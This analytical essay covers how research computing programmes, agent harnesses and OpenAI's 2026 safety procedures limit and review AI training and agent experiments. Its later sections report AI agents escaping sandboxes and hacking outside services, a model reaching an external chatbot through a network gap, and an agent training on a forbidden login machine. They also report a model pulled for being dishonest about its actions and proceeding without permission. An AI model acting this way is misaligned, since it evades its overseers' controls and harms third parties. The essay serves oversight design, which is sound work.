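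A team therefore gets its cap raised by showing in a progress report that the project is productive. Suppose a team spends its first 750,000 Discover credits training a model to find unknown flaws in software, and the model does far better than anyone expected. The team can report that it used the compute well, has a paper on the way and has a clear plan for the remaining credits. A safety reviewer would see the same result as a reason to hold the cap until someone had tested the model. Stopping a worrying run can also count against a team, because ACCESS may reduce a future Maximize award if the team leaves much of its current one unused.

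ACCESS supports only work intended for publication. Publication lets other scientists check the results, but it may also cause harm if the model is hazardous.

Most of the remaining checks concern people. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires the principal investigator to vet everyone who joins the project and ensure that no federal research-security prohibition applies to them. ACCESS also excludes people associated with organisations on several government lists, including the Entity List used for export controls. The policy forbids "automated processes not initiated by you" from using an account, which seems to let a researcher start an AI agent that submits jobs.

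A graduate student who leads an ACCESS project usually needs a signed letter from an adviser. This letter is the closest ACCESS comes to requiring someone outside its own review to approve the research. ACCESS suggests wording in which the adviser confirms that they know of the student's interest in the resources and intend to guide the work, which an adviser could sign without having read the plan. The required documents do not include approval from the university itself.

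### Requests for the National AI Research Resource

The United States has a separate programme for AI, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) announced that it will run a new operations centre with a five-year, $35 million award. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects.

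Most research on NAIRR goes through either a start-up project or a full research request. Courses and close partnerships with companies have separate routes. A start-up project lasts up to three months on one resource. The applicant fills in an online form, may add a one-page document and hears back within two weeks. The compute is capped and is mainly for testing the team's code and measuring how much compute it needs. A full research request requires a proposal of up to three pages, and the team must finish using the resources within 12 months.

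At least two reviewers read each research proposal. A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches the successful proposals to machines and may change the amount of compute. Since some providers are companies, applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the other providers. The process can take up to three months.

The start-up route works as a first stage because its measurements can support a larger request. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows how reviewers judge such evidence. In one weak example, the applicants request 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. They cite earlier experiments of about 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours but do not explain how they got from those to 72,000. In an example marked excellent,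 one training run takes about 500 A100-hours. The team plans 200 runs divided between two kinds of chip, and requests 50,000 hours on GPUs and 25,000 on the other kind.

Michael and Middelkoop compare the reviewer's task to grading a maths problem. In another of their excellent examples, the applicants request 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month from an OpenAI model, at $5 and $15 per million. The applicants put the cost at $1,335 a month, but it comes to $1,375. The error is harmless, but the review is designed to find mistakes of this kind.

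The other criteria are readiness, feasibility, the team's experience, its need for the resources and how well the project fits NAIRR's focus areas. One focus area includes the security and trustworthiness of AI, so research on preventing harm may have an advantage. No criterion covers the harm a project might cause. Applicants must declare export-controlled code, health records and other restricted material, but those declarations don't cover what the resulting model can do.

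### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, lends researchers a GPU cluster. Under the rules in force in November 2025, CAIS staff approve each project before it starts. A researcher with ordinary project access may then use any number of GPUs and GPU-hours, and the main limit is on time.

Access to the CAIS cluster normally runs until one of three review points, in early February, June and October. CAIS chose these dates to follow the submission deadlines of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, three major machine-learning conferences. An applicant can request access until the next review point or the one after it, about four or eight months. At each review point, the lead researcher must send an update to keep access. Extensions depend on the strength of the proposal and on what the team has already produced with the cluster.

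The Slurm scheduler stops jobs after 48 hours unless staff allow a longer run, which they decide case by case. Other runs don't need individual approval. People in training programmes and other early-career researchers typically have access to only some of the machines. This restriction depends on who the user is, so it would not apply to an experienced researcher with a riskier project.

CAIS requires projects on its cluster to focus on the safety of machine learning. It rejects work that improves the general capabilities of AI, such as reasoning on typical problems, even if safety improves as a result. Anyone who uses the cluster for a project outside the approved directions faces temporary or permanent suspension.

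This is a stronger check on a project's purpose than any in the ACCESS or NAIRR criteria, but safety research can also be hazardous. CAIS especially wants to support work on adversarial robustness, the study of how well models withstand inputs designed to make them misbehave. Researchers in this field often invent new attacks to study defences. Such a project would be well within scope, but its results might also help an attacker, and the published rules include no separate step for weighing that risk.

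### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has a review that directly addresses harm to society, but it controls access to grant money, not compute. The idea came from an email about a rejected grant. In Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls that his colleague Debra Satz had pointed out that existing university ethics boards considered risks to human subjects but not to human society.

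Those boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, protect study participants by considering matters such as consent, privacy and the risk of injury. Training a language model on public text usually involves no participants, so it may never reach a board. Even when there are participants, under the federal rule on human-subjects research, boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. If volunteers talked to an unusually persuasive chatbot, a board would consider their distress and privacy, but not what a fraudster might later do with the chatbot.

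The Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Researchers write a statement about the risks of their proposal and how they would reduce them. HAI first chooses the proposals it would like to fund based on academic merit, then sends them, with the statements, to a panel of faculty from different disciplines. The panel considers risks to society, to groups within it and to the world. If it has concerns, it works through them with the researchers, and HAI withholds the money until the process is complete. The Stanford Daily describes the panel members as advisers, so their influence seems to come mainly from persuasion and the delay in funding.

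*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) covers the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The study draws on the panel's comments and on surveys and interviews with the researchers. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the inclusion of different stakeholders, dual use (the chance that others could use the work for harm) and representation in data. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

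These results show that researchers will accept a condition of this kind, which was uncertain beforehand. They are weaker evidence that the review reduces harm. The people who created the review also ran the study, which relied on researchers' accounts of their own work and had no comparison group of similar proposals that skipped the review. A change in design could mean anything from dropping a dangerous experiment to finding a better dataset. The process had involved more than 250 researchers by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2024), so it has at least lasted beyond a trial year.

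The review covers only projects whose funder requires it. A Stanford researcher with other funding could train a model on an ACCESS machine without going through the panel.

### Compute as the trigger for ethical review

A university could close that gap by sending every compute request above a certain size to a panel like Stanford's. Applicants already state how much compute they want before the work begins, and the machine's usage records show whether they stay within that amount. The panel would review large training runs while the researchers could still easily change them.

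A threshold would also save reviewers' time. NAIRR has supported roughly 300 research projects a year, so reviewing all of them as Stanford did would take about seven panels, each with the workload of Stanford's panel in its first year. ACCESS already requires more detail for larger requests, and it could add a question about harm at the Accelerate tier with little extra administration.

But small experiments can be dangerous. Suppose a team downloads a model with 70 billion parameters and trains it further on 10 million tokens about breaking into computer systems. By the formula for training compute, this takes:

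6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about three hours on one H100 at the utilisation assumed earlier. The model would need several GPUs to fit in memory, and a short run would waste some GPU time, so ten times that, or 30 hours, is a safer estimate. This is equivalent to about 60 hours on an A100. At 64 credits an hour, the experiment would use less than 4,000 credits, or about 1% of the Explore limit.

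Dahan's course example would use 25 times as much compute as the hacking experiment. It gives 150 students 20 hours each on half an A100, which is equivalent to 1,500 hours on a full one. Any threshold low enough to catch the experiment would also catch the course. A large physics simulation might use more than either without producing a trained model.

If the compute used to train the downloaded model counted, as it does under the European Commission's guidelines, the hacking experiment would exceed almost any threshold. So would a student's project that adapts the same model to summarise parish records. The panel would then have to review so many harmless projects that the threshold would no longer save much time.

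Researchers would also adjust their work to the threshold. ACCESS encourages them to optimise their work to fit within a tier, which is good advice when the aim is to save machine time. If the next tier required an ethics review, a team could stay within the lower tier to avoid it, perhaps by dividing one large experiment among several grants.

Human-subjects boards use a better trigger for review: whether a study involves people, whatever its budget. A small study can need as much scrutiny as a large one. The equivalent for AI research would be to ask every compute applicant, however small the request, whether the project will train a model to find security flaws, design biological agents or persuade people, and whether the team will release the model. Proposals with worrying answers would go to a panel, and most applicants could finish the questions in minutes.

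Applicants answer such questions about their own work, and some will overlook a risk or play it down. Compute is a useful second trigger because the cluster can measure it independently. If a team described its project as a small test and then asked for 20 times as much compute, the increase could send the project back to the panel even if the answers on its form had not changed. The panel would then need to know what the model had learned to do during the first allocation, which ACCESS does not require progress reports to include.

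## Limits on experiments that AI agents launch

A researcher can give a language-model agent a goal and access to compute, and the agent then writes the code, requests the jobs, reads the results and chooses the next experiment. The researcher may have approved the project as a whole, but no person approves each run, and there can be too many runs for anyone to review.

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a system that turns published AI papers into runnable research tasks. One group of agents reproduces a paper's method on a small scale, and other agents then try to beat it. The agents ran 239,506 jobs to build the first 1,000 tasks. A person who spent one minute approving each job would have needed about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. Most of the jobs were tiny. The whole build took 2,286 GPU-hours, an average of 34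 seconds of GPU time per job.

At that pace, people can only set limits in advance and have software apply them. Lu and colleagues enforce an agent's budget in a separate program called Nexus rather than rely on a prompt that tells the agent to be careful.

### One request through Nexus

Nexus sits between the agents and the software that runs jobs on the cluster. Each project has a total budget in GPU-hours, a cap on how much compute it can use at once, a list of permitted machine types and a time limit for each job. Agents trying to beat a paper's method get 30 GPU-hours, at most two GPUs at once and at most 200 turns.

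The agent works in a container that hides the cluster's shared files, and it cannot start cluster jobs directly. It ends each turn by writing a short file to request a job or report that the work is finished. The system first checks the file's format and returns it to the agent if the format is wrong. Nexus then compares the request with the project's limits. Suppose an agent has used 22 of its 30 GPU-hours and requests two GPUs for five hours. Two GPUs are allowed, but the job could use ten GPU-hours and only eight remain. Nexus would reject the request, assuming that it counts a job at its full time limit, as Slurm does with "safe" on.

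The agent asks for three hours instead, and Nexus forwards the job to a free machine of a permitted type. If the job finishes after two hours, Nexus releases the GPUs, deducts four GPU-hours from the project's allocation and puts the logs in the agent's workspace. The system wakes the agent, which now has four GPU-hours left.

The system also saves the exact code behind every job in Git, a version-control program. Slurm's records often lack this code. Git labels each saved version with a digest of its contents, so a signed token could in principle identify the version a reviewer approved, and the scheduler could reject any other version. But an average attempt in Scientist World includes 25 experiments and six revisions of the method, and each revision would need a new approval.

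### Reviews by agents

During a long job, Nexus can also copy the latest logs into the workspace and wake the agent at a set interval. The agent can then let the job continue, cancel it or change its approach. Lu and colleagues introduced these reviews because many broken experiments show signs of trouble early, such as a missing file or a rising training loss, and cancelling them at that point saves the rest of the budget.

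Unlike in a stage review, the agent that proposed the experiment also decides whether it should continue, and Nexus lets the job continue if the agent doesn't answer in time. That default makes sense when the worst outcome is a few wasted GPU-hours, but a hazardous experiment should stop unless somebody renews it.

The process for building tasks has something closer to a staged cap. Nine agents work on each paper in sequence, each with its own GPU-hour budget and a milestone it must reach before the next agent starts. The next agent audits the claimed milestone and can send the work back. The system rotates between models from different companies, so that errors one model tends to miss are less likely to remain. Lu and colleagues report that later checks reversed earlier work in 37% of the tasks.

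That figure suggests that the second agent doesn't simply approve the first agent's claims, but it is hard to know how many errors both agents missed without a sample checked by people. The reviewing agents check whether the code runs and whether the evidence supports the paper's claim, so an agent that faithfully reproduced a dangerous method would pass.

### What the GPU-hour budget leaves out

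Nexus counts an hour on any GPU as one GPU-hour, although the cluster contains A100s, H100s and the newer H200s. An agent can therefore do more computation within its budget if its jobs happen to run on the faster chips, a limitation that Lu and colleagues acknowledge. If a machine fails during a job, the system restarts the job from the beginning and doesn't count the lost work toward the project's usage. This is fair to the agent, but the recorded total can be lower than the compute actually used.

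The budget also leaves out the compute that the agents use to think. During the build, the agents' models read 51 billion tokens and wrote 231 million. If the models used 100 billion parameters for each token (an invented figure), the inference formula given earlier would put the reading alone at:

2 × 100 billion × 51 billion ≈ 1.0 × 10²² FLOP

At the H100 rate used earlier, the 2,286 GPU-hours of experiments come to about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a third as much. Reading could use far less compute than estimated, because model providers can store and reuse text that a model has already processed. Still, the agents' own inference may use as much compute as their experiments, and when it runs on a provider's machines, it doesn't appear in the cluster's records. A cap on an agent's tokens or turns limits some of this unrecorded compute.

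### What the results say about the limits

Lu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten of the cheaper tasks. The agents beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they started from its code, and in 74% when they had to design a method from scratch. The system measured these gains on test data that the agents couldn't see while they worked.

The compute that an attempt used explained almost none of the variation in scores. This evidence is too weak to show that a lower cap would barely reduce scores, or that a cap does little to restrain what agents achieve. Every attempt had the same 30-hour ceiling, the tasks were chosen partly because they were inexpensive to run, and each agent decided how much of its budget to use. An agent that is stuck may use more GPU-hours than one that finds a good method quickly, which would hide any benefit from extra compute. Giving the same agents 3, 30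 and 300 GPU-hours on the same tasks would be much more informative.

The budget for building tasks was 70 GPU-hours per paper, but the median paper used 0.4, and all 1,000 papers together used about 3% of the 70,000 GPU-hours allowed. The caps could have stopped a runaway project, but a typical paper's use could have grown more than a hundredfold before reaching the cap. A safety limit on an agent would have to be much closer to its expected use, so that an unexpected increase would prompt someone to investigate.

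### A written rule on a Slurm cluster

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent design an image-recognition model over about ten weeks. It submitted some 150 jobs to a shared Slurm cluster and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The whole Scientist World build used slightly less GPU time but ran more than a thousand times as many jobs. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran one experiment at a time and averaged about two jobs a day, so a person could easily have approved each one. The researchers chose to intervene only occasionally, mainly to start new phases and fix recurring mistakes.

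This agent had an ordinary terminal on the cluster, so it could do things that the container in Scientist World prevents, such as running programs on a login machine, the computer where users connect to edit files and submit jobs. Training there slows the machine for everyone else. It also bypasses Slurm, so the compute doesn't count toward any cap.

The written instructions forbade training on the login machine, but the agent tried it early in the project. One passage of the paper mentions a single observed violation, while another says the agent tried twice. The researchers then installed a wrapper script that rejects training commands outside a Slurm job.

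Even one violation shows that the written rule wasn't enough for this agent, which is a good reason to enforce such rules in software. But it is weak evidence of how often agents break rules. If the 150 jobs were independent chances to break this rule, one violation gives an estimated rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 3.7%. The chances weren't really independent, though, because the researchers kept revising the instructions and the known attempts came early.

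It is also unclear why the agent broke the rule. Around the same time, it mistook queued jobs for running ones and declared its work finished as soon as it had submitted a job. All three errors look more like confusion about how a cluster works than an attempt to escape a limit. The researchers spent one or two hours a day watching for such problems during active phases, and the count excludes any violation they missed.

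Safdar and Saadeldin consider the problem fixed, but that is only weak evidence that the wrapper works, because the agent may have stopped trying. A wrapper that recognises training commands should prevent the same mistake, but an agent with a terminal might start training with a command the wrapper doesn't recognise. It is safer to let the agent use GPUs only through the program that counts them.

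The study also gives a reason to doubt an agent's reviews of its own work. Near the end, the agent found a small improvement and then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should move to a fundamentally different design, but it usually proposed another variation next. The researchers eventually ended the project and decided against a longer final run, which would have taken another week on H100s to confirm a gain of 0.26 percentage points.

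Safdar and Saadeldin suspect that their procedure caused much of this behaviour, because it kept only changes that immediately improved on the best model so far. They studied only one agent on one project, so they can't separate the procedure's effect from the agent's own tendencies. Either way, an agent can correctly describe a reason to stop and still carry on, so a stage review should depend on someone or something other than the agent.

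### Small trials before full runs

Praxist, a research system from the company Sapient Intelligence, separates the agents that run experiments from the agents that decide what to pursue. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in rounds. In each round, several agents run different experiments in parallel, and an outside program scores the results. A panel of agents then reviews the round. One builds the strongest case from the evidence, another looks for unsupported claims, and a third balances effort between approaches. A chair agent decides which lines of work to continue, stop, check again or explore.

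Each result has a label showing whether the system has tested it with a quick check, a partial trial or a full evaluation. A high score from a quick check cannot replace a result from a full evaluation. A promising preliminary result can still lead to further work, and the chair can ask for a repeat before other agents build on it.

Checking ideas quickly before running the best ones in full can save a lot of compute. Suppose an agent has eight ideas, a quick check takes half a GPU-hour and a full run takes 20. Running all eight in full would take 160 GPU-hours, while checking all eight and then running the best two in full would take 44. The drawback is that an idea that works only at full scale may be dropped. This limitation is more serious for safety, because a quick check may end long before a model develops the ability that a reviewer is worried about.

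The panel directs the work within separate hard limits. In a test on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, Praxist could run up to eight single-GPU experiments at once on each task. Most tasks had a 24-hour time limit, which effectively capped each of those tasks at 192 GPU-hours.

Praxist earned medals on 60 of the 75 tasks, compared with 55 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The recorded spending on language models was about $3,054 for Praxist and $38,370 for Claude Code. Praxist used a DeepSeek model and Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.8, so much of the saving could come from the cheaper model rather than from how Praxist stages its work. Each system also went through the tasks only once.

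Li and colleagues' audit of their results matters more for a staged cap. They rejected 90,423 attempts in total and excluded any that descended from what they call contaminated work. On nine tasks, they had to replace the whole line of work behind the previous best result, which lowered the medal on four of them. If a high score had automatically unlocked more compute, some of that compute would have gone to work that later failed the audit. A score should therefore pass an independent check before it raises a cap, especially when the agent that produced the score also gets the extra compute.

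### Four runs and four checks

A reproduction study by an independent researcher uses a stricter design that could be adapted for agents. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) tried to reproduce LeWorldModel, which learns to predict how a simple simulated world changes after each action. Singh could afford four training runs on a rented GPU, at about $6 each, and did everything else on a laptop. A run that failed for a preventable reason would have wasted a quarter of the budget.

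Singh therefore set four checks for each run. The first copies the saved code into an empty folder and confirms that nothing is missing. The second compares the settings with the original study, requires a reason for every difference, and trains briefly on the laptop to catch obvious faults. The third is built into each evaluation and withholds the success rate if the test images differ too much from the training data.

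The fourth check is a statement, written and saved before the launch, of which conclusions each possible outcome would and would not justify. Singh's prediction for one run was wrong, and the statement made that impossible to deny. For a stage review, an agent or its supervisor could likewise state in advance which result would justify ten times as much compute and which would end the project. Without such a statement, almost any result can be used to argue for another run, because a good result can be taken as a sign that the method works and a bad one can be blamed on too little training.

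A limit of four runs also leaves time for a person to read every statement, which would be impossible with 239,506 jobs. An organisation could combine the approaches, letting agents run short jobs within an automatic budget and requiring a written statement and a person's sign-off for longer ones. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, a one-day threshold would have exempted the median run, which took two and a half hours, and required sign-off for the multi-day runs that used most of the compute. The threshold would miss short hazardous experiments, such as the fine-tuning run on hacking discussed earlier, so the subjects an agent may work on would need a separate review.

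Singh's checks were useful but far from complete. Most of the check failures Singh investigated came from faults in the checks themselves. The third check exists because planning tests for three of the paid runs had used a simplified environment that looked almost right but made the results worthless. In another test, the original authors' model reached only 46% of its goals even though every check had passed. Singh became suspicious because the model kept overshooting its targets, and found that the test was supplying actions at the wrong scale. With the scale corrected, the model reached 84%.

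## How OpenAI held and re-authorized its training runs in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice between July and October 2026, both times after AI agents got past the restrictions on their environments. Between the pauses, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning (RL) run while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. These decisions resemble stage reviews, and they involved far more compute than a university cluster has. Nearly everything known about them comes from OpenAI.

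### The July shutdown and the August hold

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training and then restored it with heavy restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) dates the shutdown to 20 July.

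OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that the company paused inference with its most capable models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

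In effect, OpenAI withdrew permission for a whole class of experiments and required each one to qualify again. A cluster owner could do the same if it found a fault in its approval process. The post doesn't name the people who cleared the workloads, so it is unclear whether anyone independent of the research teams took part.

OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them in tests and extend the monitoring.

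A second concern arose before this work was finished. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model at the critical capability level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore restricted Astra to its most secure research environments. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them there, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

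On 18 August, the largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI was using smaller training runs and evaluations to study how its models behaved, test the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend).

### Where the compute went

The July shutdown caused a sharp fall in RL training compute because teams had to rebuild their work for the restricted environment. The August restrictions on Astra mostly shifted compute to other models instead. In the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

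These percentages also reveal how large a share Astra had. If A is the Astra-class allocation before the restrictions and B is the allocation to all other models, then:

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

For every 1,000 GPUs in these workloads before the restrictions, about 255 were running Astra-class models and 745 were running other models. Afterwards, the numbers were 104 and 873, so the total fell by only about 2%, to 977.

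OpenAI considers this pattern consistent with researchers switching to other models, and staff gave anecdotal accounts of doing so. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says, "The compute moved rather than stopped." The data cover one week at one company, and work on other models might have grown anyway as teams recovered from the July shutdown. But the freed GPUs probably didn't stand idle, because GPUs are expensive and researchers usually have more experiments than they can run.

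Such a switch isn't necessarily a failure, because restricting the most dangerous model should move work to less dangerous ones. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so models outside the restriction had already done serious damage. To reduce risky experimentation overall, an organisation has to limit what all its capable models can do. The July shutdown came closer to that because it affected a service that many experiments shared.

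### The compute cost of monitoring

By August, OpenAI also required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and for all Astra inference with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to AI investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

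OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. If an RL run uses 10,000 GPU-hours to generate attempts and 5,000 to update the model's parameters, monitoring the attempts would take another 2,000 GPU-hours and raise the total from 15,000 to 17,000, about 13%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its compute it monitors, so the increase across the whole company is unknown. OpenAI also reports substantial engineering work and research delays, but gives no figures for either.

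If monitoring counted toward a project's compute cap, the team could run more experiments by monitoring less. An organisation should therefore budget for monitoring separately or reserve a fixed share of each allocation for it.

### Whether "smaller runs first" is a staged cap

OpenAI's August hold shared several features with a staged cap. Smaller runs could proceed, but a larger one had to wait, and the company wanted specific kinds of evidence before going ahead with it. But OpenAI published no limit in FLOP or GPU-hours, and "largest planned" identifies a run only to someone who knows the plans. If that run needed 10²⁶ FLOP, an outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI would have allowed one half as large.

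The company has given one indication of scale. Astra came out of its largest training run up to that point, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A run of that size uses 2.4 million GPU-hours a day. At the H100 rate used earlier, this comes to:

2.4 million × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per day

The run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, reach 3.4 × 10²⁵ in ten and 3.4 × 10²⁶ in a hundred. The number of GPUs gives only a rough idea of the total compute without the length of the run, the type of chip and the utilisation. That number also describes Astra's training, but the run that OpenAI held back was probably for a later model, since it was still on hold on 18 August and Astra came out on 3 September.

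OpenAI based the holds on evidence about behaviour and capability, not on a compute figure. It acted in July because of an attack and in August because of tests of what Astra could do. A compute cap might still have limited how far a model developed before someone tested it.

The August post also doesn't specify which results would have kept the large run on hold, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a decision to go ahead meant that the smaller runs had met a standard or only that OpenAI had waited long enough. Singh's saved predictions, described earlier, show how a researcher can commit to such a standard in advance.

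Even with clear criteria, success at a small scale may not carry over to a larger one. RL rewards a model for finding ways to succeed, and a longer run gives it more chances to find one that its developers did not foresee. In remarks quoted by The Indian Express, OpenAI doubts that arguments for AI safety can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Small runs can therefore reveal faults in the safeguards, but they can't establish that a much larger run is safe.

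OpenAI's hold was a stage review of one planned run. To make it a staged cap that others could check, the company would need to record a compute limit and the conditions for raising it. It could keep the limit from competitors by giving it only to an outside assessor.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached an external chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour and a person acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically as staff had expected, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

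Under OpenAI's August procedure, the safety, security and research teams should be paged when a critical security boundary has likely been violated. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert fell under this rule, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed.

The August rule relied on people to stop the run. For long-running agents used inside the company, OpenAI had described a monitor that can pause the session and leave a person to decide whether to continue. That is a better default for a hazardous experiment because the work stays paused while people resolve any confusion, although false alarms also interrupt good experiments.

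OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家). Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The two reports are consistent if the pause began on the day of the incident, but both relied on OpenAI's own account.

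The incident is evidence that the safeguards OpenAI had added since July were incomplete, but also that the monitoring worked this time. The weak point was between noticing a problem and stopping the run. A smaller compute cap would not have fixed that unless the run happened to reach the cap first.

During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that this case was separate from the paused models, in an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Cancelling a release doesn't limit research, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs.

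### Safety cases and the reviewers' veto

On 29 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for approving such runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a given setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on that history to examine safety cases for AI, and defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, including during training.

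A safety case for training is harder to write because the model doesn't exist yet. The case has to rest on evidence from smaller or earlier models, and on safeguards that should hold even if the new model behaves badly.

Under the guidelines, a company should prepare a safety case before it starts frontier RL training and submit it to several senior managers, each of whom can veto the run. IT之家 lists the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The research leaders responsible for the run should be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this.

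A veto for each reviewer is stricter than a majority vote or a single sign-off. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But the reviewers read the same safety case. If it omits a crucial test result, all three may miss the flaw for the same reason, and the chance of that could be close to 30%. The veto helps most when at least one reviewer can order separate tests or consult someone outside the team.

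All the listed reviewers work for OpenAI, and at least one is likely to want the run to go ahead, but the veto could still have force. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web. He also warned that developers were losing a useful source of evidence because models increasingly reason in ways they do not put into words. If he is right, safety cases that rely on reading a model's reasoning will become weaker.

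Performance reviews give research leaders a personal reason to take the safety case seriously, but they may also give leaders a reason to play down incidents. The guidelines recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents did, for example in storage that nobody can edit afterwards, which would make incidents harder to play down.

Under the guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, for example because the person on call is asleep. This rule would not have stopped the September run by itself, because a reviewer had acknowledged that alert. Since acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody saw it, a safer rule would pause the run unless someone with the authority to continue it records a decision to do so.

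OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring another model's attempts. Stopping a run doesn't undo its influence on other models. If the misaligned model had already scored a million attempts for another training run, a reviewer would need to know that before approving that run.

OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and expects the guidelines to change, according to The Indian Express. The guidelines cover only RL training, not pre-training or the use of finished models. OpenAI had begun applying them, but it published them without an example of a completed safety case or a vetoed run, so outsiders cannot yet judge how demanding the reviewers are.

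Three US government agencies recommended a similar procedure in October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes their voluntary practices, which include a structured risk assessment before a training run and a decision by leaders on when the work may start or resume. The agencies also recommend independent external auditors. Like OpenAI's guidelines, the practices leave final approval with the organisation that wants to do the research.

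### A central control for stopping jobs

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that connects safety case approval to the inference engine, the software that runs its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room. The job sends this ID with each request for model output, and the inference engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.

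To stop a job, a monitoring system or a researcher sends an instruction with the job's ID. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the inference engines reject its later requests, so stopping it doesn't depend on the job's own code. OpenAI chose this design because research code is spread across many teams and changes often, while the inference engines share a few central paths.

This is stricter than Slurm's signed credential, which the machines check only when a job starts. It also makes permission easy to withdraw. A signed token valid until the end of March would work until then unless the scheduler also checked a list of cancelled tokens. Control Room in effect checks such a list throughout the job.

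A terminated job may keep generating output for up to 35 seconds, because OpenAI briefly stores recent authorizations so that Control Room can handle the volume of requests. The table compares this delay with the others described above, for an imaginary run on 100,000 GPUs.

| Delay | Length | GPU-hours used in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room's maximum after an instruction to stop | 35 seconds | 970 |
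| Issuing an alert and deciding on it under the August procedure | Up to 1 hour | 100,000 |
| Acknowledged alert to manual shutdown in September | About 2.5 hours | 250,000 |

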